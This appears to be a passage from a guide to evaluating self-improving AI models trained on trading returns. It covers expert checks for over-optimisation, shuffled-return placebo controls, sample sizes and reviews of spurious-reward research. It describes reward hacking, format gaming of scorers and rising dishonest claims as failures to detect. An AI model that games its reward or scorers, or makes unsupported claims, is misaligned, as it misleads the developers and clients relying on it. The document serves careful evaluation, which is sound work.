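A developer can look for the peak by comparing the substitute with people at fixed intervals. Before training, the developer sets aside 200 briefs for each check and saves the starting model. Every 50 steps, the current and starting models write a memo on each brief. A blind panel of experts from outside the loop chooses the better memo in each pair, and the substitute scores the same pairs. Both results are then win rates against the starting model, so they fit on one graph. Suppose the results are:

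| Training step | Substitute prefers the new memo | Experts prefer the new memo |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 58% |
| 100 | 74% | 65% |
| 150 | 82% | 66% |
| 200 | 88% | 60% |
| 250 | 92% | 54% |

With 200 pairs, each expert figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the fall from 66% to 60% could be chance. By step 250 the fall is 12 points, or 2.5 standard errors, but most of the improvement has been lost by then.

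The rule should therefore require the developer to pause when there is no evidence that the memos are still improving, even without proof that they are getting worse. For example, the developer could commit in advance to pausing when the substitute score has risen over two successive checks but the experts' win rate hasn't. In the table, this happens at step 200. The experts then compare the versions from steps 150 and 200 on 400 new briefs. If they prefer the earlier version 56% of the time, which is 2.4 standard errors above an even split, the developer goes back to it.

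The developer doesn't have to find the exact peak. On the 2022 curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4, stopping anywhere between d = 3.5 and d = 6 keeps about 95% of the best possible gain. Checking early matters more, because widely spaced checks could miss a peak as early as the one in the story experiments. If an expert needs ten minutes for each pair, five checks take about 170 hours, which is expensive but feasible for a product that will advise cities.

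Between expert checks, the developer can track signals that take less work to collect, such as memo length, sentence length, repeated phrases and scores from a second rubric that the loop never uses. In the experiments by Motwani and colleagues, the model's word choice also became steadily less varied under a fixed rubric, and some stories began to contain stray words in other languages. None of these signals measures quality, but a sudden change in any of them is a reason to bring the next expert check forward.

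The developer should use the experts' choices only to decide when to stop. If the developer also trains on those choices, they become part of the substitute score, and the next check needs different experts. Even without that training, picking the best of five checks favours a lucky result, so the 66% at step 150 is probably a little too high. A final panel should compare the chosen version with the starting model on new briefs, and the developer should report that result.

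If the experts can say what went wrong, the developer can add a criterion for it and restart the loop from the last good version. For example, if they find that the newer memos state every forecast with the same confidence, the developer could reward wider ranges for less certain forecasts. This might correct the problem, but it could also teach the model to attach wide ranges to everything, so the next panel should check for that too.

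## A full transfer test, worked with numbers

A developer can test whether improvement from trading carries over to other work by training several copies of one model, changing only what each copy learns from, and comparing how well they do that other work. The design below is for a self-improvement loop that updates a model's weights. The trading result should already have passed the checks for luck, leaks and market exposure.

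### Decisions before training

Suppose the developer claims that training on returns makes the model write better strategy memos for industries outside finance. The developer has to define "better" as something measurable, such as how often a blind panel of experts prefers the new memo, and name the main comparison. In this example, the main comparison is between a copy trained on real returns and a copy trained on shuffled returns, which carry no information about which trades were good.

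The developer then picks the smallest improvement worth having, say a win rate of 55%, and sorts every possible result by its 95% confidence interval:

- The claim passes if the interval lies above 50% and reaches 55%.
- It fails if the whole interval lies below 55%.
- There is no verdict if the interval contains both 50% and 55%.

Without a rule for failure, the developer can call any disappointing result inconclusive. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) set such a rule for an experiment on coding models. Two groups of runs used the same 250 tasks, random seeds and compute. One group earned rewards from the tasks' original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and the other from much more thorough tests. Zhang registered in advance that a gap between the groups of less than 1.5 percentage points on new tasks would count as negligible. The gap was 0.20 points, with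 an upper bound of 0.75. Because even the upper bound was below 1.5, the result is evidence that the flawed tests did little harm in these short runs, which is a stronger finding than a failure to detect harm.

The plan also needs a limit on dishonesty that applies whatever the win rate. In this example, the claim fails if the share of memos with a false or unsupported statement is more than three percentage points higher with real returns than with shuffled ones. People should do at least part of this check. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), AI judges agreed closely with human labels on abusive or dangerous content (kappa above 0.88), but less closely on sycophancy (kappa 0.61). Such judges could miss a memo that tells a client what the client wants to hear.

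### Targets at increasing distance

The memos are the main target. Four others show how far any gain reaches.

| Target | Example for a model trained on shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another market | Forecast moves in currencies | Correlation with later moves |
| Event forecasts | Estimate the chance that a new regulation passes | Brier score |
| Expert judgment within finance | Pick out the news an investor needs | Agreement with investors' recorded choices |
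| Strategy memos for other industries | Advise a hospital group, a port, or a city planning a congestion charge | Blind panel's preference |
| Research proposals | Propose a study in a field the panel knows | Blind panel's preference |

For the targets with recorded answers, the developer hides the answers from the loop until training ends.

A gain on tasks similar to the training tasks shouldn't count as a gain on very different ones. *FinEvo* (2026) describes a loop that trained a model to build and debug financial spreadsheets. On an outside benchmark, the model completed 57 of 297 tasks, up from 39. Thirteen of the 18 extra successes came from filling in templates, which was not part of the training. The paper attributes this to skills that all these tasks share, such as tracing how one figure depends on another. That is plausible, but filling in a template is still spreadsheet work,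 and some of the gain could come from better file handling.

Research proposals are the farthest target and the hardest to score. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers scored a mix of AI proposals and real 2026 papers without knowing which was which, and each document received two reviews. Mixing in real papers would help here too, because reviewers who know that every proposal comes from a model may mark them all down. AI judges are not yet a safe replacement for human reviewers. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), AI judges' novelty scores for 98 proposals correlated with experts' scores at 0.39. That nearly matched the estimate for human reviewers, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.30 to +0.25, so the AI judges could have been much worse.

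If the developer tests four extra targets at the 5% level each, chance alone gives at least one false success about 19% of the time. Holm's procedure keeps that chance to at most 5%. It compares the smallest of the four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first that isn't below its threshold. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness in language models, applies this correction within groups of tests declared in advance. The developer still tests the memos at the full 5% level because it named them as the main target.

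### Five copies of one model

All the copies start from the same model:

- The starting copy gets no further training.
- The real-returns copy goes through the loop as the developer built it.
- The shuffled-returns copy goes through the same loop with the returns attached to the wrong shares.
- The maths copy spends the same compute on problems that a verifier can check.
- The direct copy spends the same compute practising strategy memos, with readers from outside the final panel supplying the scores.

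| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Real returns v start | Everything that training changed, whatever the cause |
| Shuffled returns v start | The effect of extra training without useful information about trades |
| Real returns v shuffled returns | What the model learned from the returns themselves |
| Real returns v maths | Whether returns teach more than another checkable task |
| Direct v start | How far memos can improve, and whether the panel can detect it |

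The transfer ratio divides by the direct copy's gain, so it is usable only if direct training works. *FinanceHarness* (2026) reports that training a system on financial research reports, with an AI judge's scores as the reward, added only 0.4 points, which is too small a gain to divide by. If the panel doesn't clearly prefer the direct copy's memos to the starting copy's, either the training or the panel has failed, and the memo test can't show whether the improvement transferred.

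To get a ratio for any other target, the developer needs a separate direct copy for that target. The comparison between real and shuffled returns needs no extra training, so a developer on a limited budget can report only that comparison for the other targets.

### How to shuffle returns

On each date, the developer randomly shuffles the returns among the shares, so a well-argued case for buying an airline may earn the return of a bank. The copy trained on these shuffled returns gets the same prompts, writes as many answers and receives rewards drawn from the same set of returns, but a good pick no longer earns more on average than a bad one.

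The developer should keep each shuffle fixed throughout a training run, because a real share has the same outcome every time it appears in training. If the developer redraws the shuffle on each pass, the errors partly average out, and the shuffled copy trains on a different kind of noise from the real one. The developer should draw a new shuffle for each new run.

Returns should also be measured relative to the market. Shuffling within a date leaves that date's average return unchanged, so with plain returns both copies could learn to buy whenever the market is rising. If the loop uses an AI judge, as Sun and colleagues' loop does, the judge keeps scoring what each copy actually writes. Any improvement due to the judge then appears in both copies and cancels out when the two are compared.

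Before looking at any memos, the developer checks that the real-returns copy forecasts new returns better than the shuffled one. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 between forecasts and returns takes about (2.8 / 0.05)² = 3,100 independent outcomes. If the real-returns copy is no better, the developer has no evidence that the loop learned anything from returns, and better memos from that copy would need another explanation.

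### Why random rewards can raise scores

A shuffled copy is worth running because random feedback can also raise a model's scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and rewarded its answers at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. A developer who ran only the correct-answer version would have credited correct feedback with a gain that random feedback could mostly reproduce.

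The effect depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse with such rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the training method's cap on how far one update can raise the probability of a piece of text. The cap is proportional to the text's current probability, so with a 20% cap, a phrase at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Training may therefore strengthen the model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. This model often reasoned in Python code, which it could not run, and it was right more often when it did so. Random rewards raised the share of answers that used Python from 65% to over 90%.

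Later studies dispute the explanation:

- Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains.
- Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that some papers, including this one, understate how good the starting models were, which inflates the gains.
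- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the cap has too small an effect to teach the model anything useful. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models.
- Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated maths problems too, which leaked questions cannot explain. The size of the gain depended on how far the starting model's earlier training had progressed.

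*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. A trading developer doesn't need to settle it, because under any of these explanations a model can improve after training for reasons unrelated to what its rewards were meant to teach. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards "as diagnostic controls", and the shuffled copy is such a control.

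The placebo effect on memos may be small. When Jiang and colleagues tried random rewards on open-ended tasks, their model's average score rose by only one point. But the effect varies so much between models that the developer has to measure it on the model in question.

One shuffled run isn't enough to measure it. Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to 16 runs of one model that began at 13.5% accuracy. The runs gained 13.7 points on average, but the best gained 43.5, finishing at 57.0%. They also trained a model on meaningless strings of text with random rewards. With a standard maths instruction around the text, its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but without the instruction it never exceeded 23%. The shuffled copy therefore needs exactly the same instructions as the real one.

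### How many comparisons

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the size of such tests. For a win rate w against an even split, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (w − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. The 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split choice. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 independent comparisons, and detecting a 60% win rate takes about 195. For 90% power, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives about 1,050 and 263.

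With 780 comparisons, the 95% interval extends 3.5 points either way. The claim passes if the observed win rate is above 53.5% and fails if it is below 51.5%. If the two copies are equally good, the test has about an 80% chance of returning a clear failure, so it is as good at refuting the claim as at supporting it.

The developer should set the sample size from the smallest improvement worth having. Lee instead suggests estimating the effect from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and planning the full test around that estimate. In his example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments implies a full test of about 730 judgments. But the standard error of that pilot is seven points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 63%. A pilot is more useful for finding unclear briefs and careless judges.

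Repeated judgments on the same brief add less information than judgments on new briefs. If m judgments share a brief and have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four experts per brief and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and 780 judgments become nearly 1,500. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, 8,387 observations were worth only about 870 independent ones, because each test item supplied about 133. Repeating a whole task has the same problem. The factors reported in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) imply that 13 repeats of one programming task were worth between 1 and 5.5 separate tasks.

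Experts also have lasting tastes. Suppose each expert's true preference for one copy differs from the panel's average by about five percentage points. Two judgments by the same expert then have a correlation of 0.05² / 0.25 = 0.01. Even this small correlation makes the factor 1.49 if each expert judges 50 pairs.

Variation between training runs adds error that more judgments can't remove. Suppose the developer trains ten real and ten shuffled copies in pairs, and the true win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of three points. This adds a standard error of 3/√10, or 0.95 points. To keep the total error the same, the developer needs about 1,100 independent comparisons instead of 780. Multiplying by 1.49 for the experts gives roughly 1,630, each on its own brief. At ten minutes each, that is about 270 hours for one comparison between copies. A developer who only wants to detect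 a 60% win rate needs about 315 comparisons, or 52 hours.

Targets with right and wrong answers are cheaper, because both copies can answer the same questions. Only the questions on which exactly one copy is right say anything about which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest difference that such a test will detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(share of such questions / number of questions)

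The test can detect a difference of 4.0 points if exactly one copy is right on 20% of 1,000 finance questions, and 2.0 points if that share is 5%.

### Five possible results for the memos

The figures in this table are invented. Each row is a different possible outcome of the whole experiment, and every win rate has a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.5 points. In all five rows, the panel prefers the direct copy's memos to the starting copy's 75% of the time, so the test is working. For the "same format" column, an editor who doesn't know which copy wrote which memo rewrites both to the same length, layout and tone without changing what they claim.

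| Outcome | Real v start | Shuffled v start | Real v shuffled | Real v shuffled, same format | Memos with a false or unsupported claim, shuffled / real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real transfer | 63% | 52% | 61% | 60% | 4% / 4% |
| General effect of training | 62% | 61% | 51% | 50% | 4% / 4% |
| Change of style only | 61% | 52% | 59% | 51% | 4% / 4% |
| Harm to honesty | 64% | 52% | 62% | 61% | 4% / 11% |
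| No verdict | 55% | 52% | 53% | 53% | 4% / 5% |

A developer who published only the first column would appear to have succeeded in all five rows.

In the top row, the real-returns copy beats the shuffled one by a clear margin and keeps its lead after the rewriting. An evaluator may conclude that this model learned something from returns that improves this kind of memo. On the log-odds scale, the real-returns copy's gain over the starting copy is 0.48 of the direct copy's gain. The shuffled copy's gain is 0.07, so about 0.41 comes from the returns themselves. The maths copy shows whether trading was necessary. If it also wins 63% against the starting copy, practice on maths works equally well and doesn't require waiting for markets. The next step is to repeat the experiment on a model from another family, as Chuyifei Zhang did with two more, because Shao and colleagues found large differences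 between families. The conclusion extends to research proposals only if those improved too.

The next row shows the general effect of training. The model does write better memos, which is good news for someone who wants only that. But the shuffled copy improved just as much, and the interval for the main comparison, 47.5% to 54.5%, is below 55%, so the claim about returns has failed. Higher trading profits in future would be no reason to expect better memos. The developer should find out what did help, perhaps the AI judge or practice at writing a case, and train on that without the trading.

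A change of style can look like transfer until the editor removes it. Real returns can favour a style if, for example, answers that give precise figures happen to accompany better trades. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured a similar illusion in maths-trained models. Standard scoring programs showed an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice questions outside maths. Many of these programs looked for the answer in a special box, which the trained models had learned to use. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also read answers in the surrounding text, the gain fell to 4.0 points. In a larger model with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

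Style has some value in a memo, and an editor could also accidentally remove a clearer line of argument. To check for this, the developer can have the editor rewrite the direct copy's memos too. If those memos also lose their advantage, the rewriting removes too much. Otherwise, the sensible next step is to describe the new style in the starting copy's instructions, which may produce the same improvement without training.

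In the fourth row, the memos win more often but are nearly three times as likely to contain a false or unsupported claim. The seven-point rise exceeds the three-point limit, so the transfer claim fails whatever the win rate, and nobody should use the current real-returns copy to advise clients. The shuffled copy shows no such rise, so training on real returns is the likely cause. The evaluator should next check pairs where neither memo contains a false claim. If the real-returns copy no longer wins those, the panel may have been rewarding its false claims. If it still wins, a useful skill may have transferred along with the fault, and the developer can add an honesty score to the reward and repeat the test with a new, hidden honesty check.

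The main interval in the last row runs from 49.5% to 56.5%, so the model may have learned nothing useful from training on returns, or enough to matter, and it would be a mistake to call this "no effect". Doubling the number of both independent comparisons and training runs would make the interval too narrow to contain both 50% and 55%. But if a developer tests at the 5% level, doubles the sample only after a disappointing result and tests again, the false-positive rate is about 8%. The plan should therefore set a stricter threshold that accounts for testing twice, or the developer should start a new test with new briefs.

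Results on the other targets limit what the developer can claim from a success. If the real-returns copy also beats the shuffled one in another market and on event forecasts, but not on research proposals, the developer can claim transfer as far as memos. A gain on proposals alone would be odd, because the tasks closer to trading would have shown no gain. An evaluator should suspect chance or style and repeat the test before believing the result.

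### A version for outsiders

A buyer usually can't train the developer's model but may be able to use it. If the developer built it on an open model, the starting version is public too. The buyer can then give both versions the same 200 new briefs and the best available instructions, and ask experts to choose between the two memos for each brief, judging each pair once. At ten minutes a pair, the judging takes about 33 hours. The free software library *evalci* (2026) can calculate the required sample size, allow for repeated judgments and apply Holm's correction.

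The buyer should also have the pairs rewritten in one format, check the memos for false claims, and save every output. Someone else can then rescore the outputs, as Lyu did, without running either model again.

With 200 comparisons, the interval extends about seven points either way. If the new version wins half of them, the buyer can rule out a 60% win rate and reject the developer's claim of a large improvement without a placebo. If it wins 62%, the memos have probably improved, but the buyer can't tell whether returns were the reason. That matters if the buyer is paying for the promise that more trading will keep improving the model.

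The buyer should next ask for a shuffled-returns copy. The developer already has the loop, the prompts and the data, so it only needs to rearrange one column and run the training again. If that is too expensive at full size, the developer can use a smaller model, with several runs of each kind. Researchers can run a similar experiment without the developer's help. Yin and colleagues needed three hours per run for a four-billion-parameter model. At that rate, ten runs of each of the four trained copies would take about five days on a machine with eight graphics processors. The result would be evidence about training on returns in general, but the developer's model could still behave differently.
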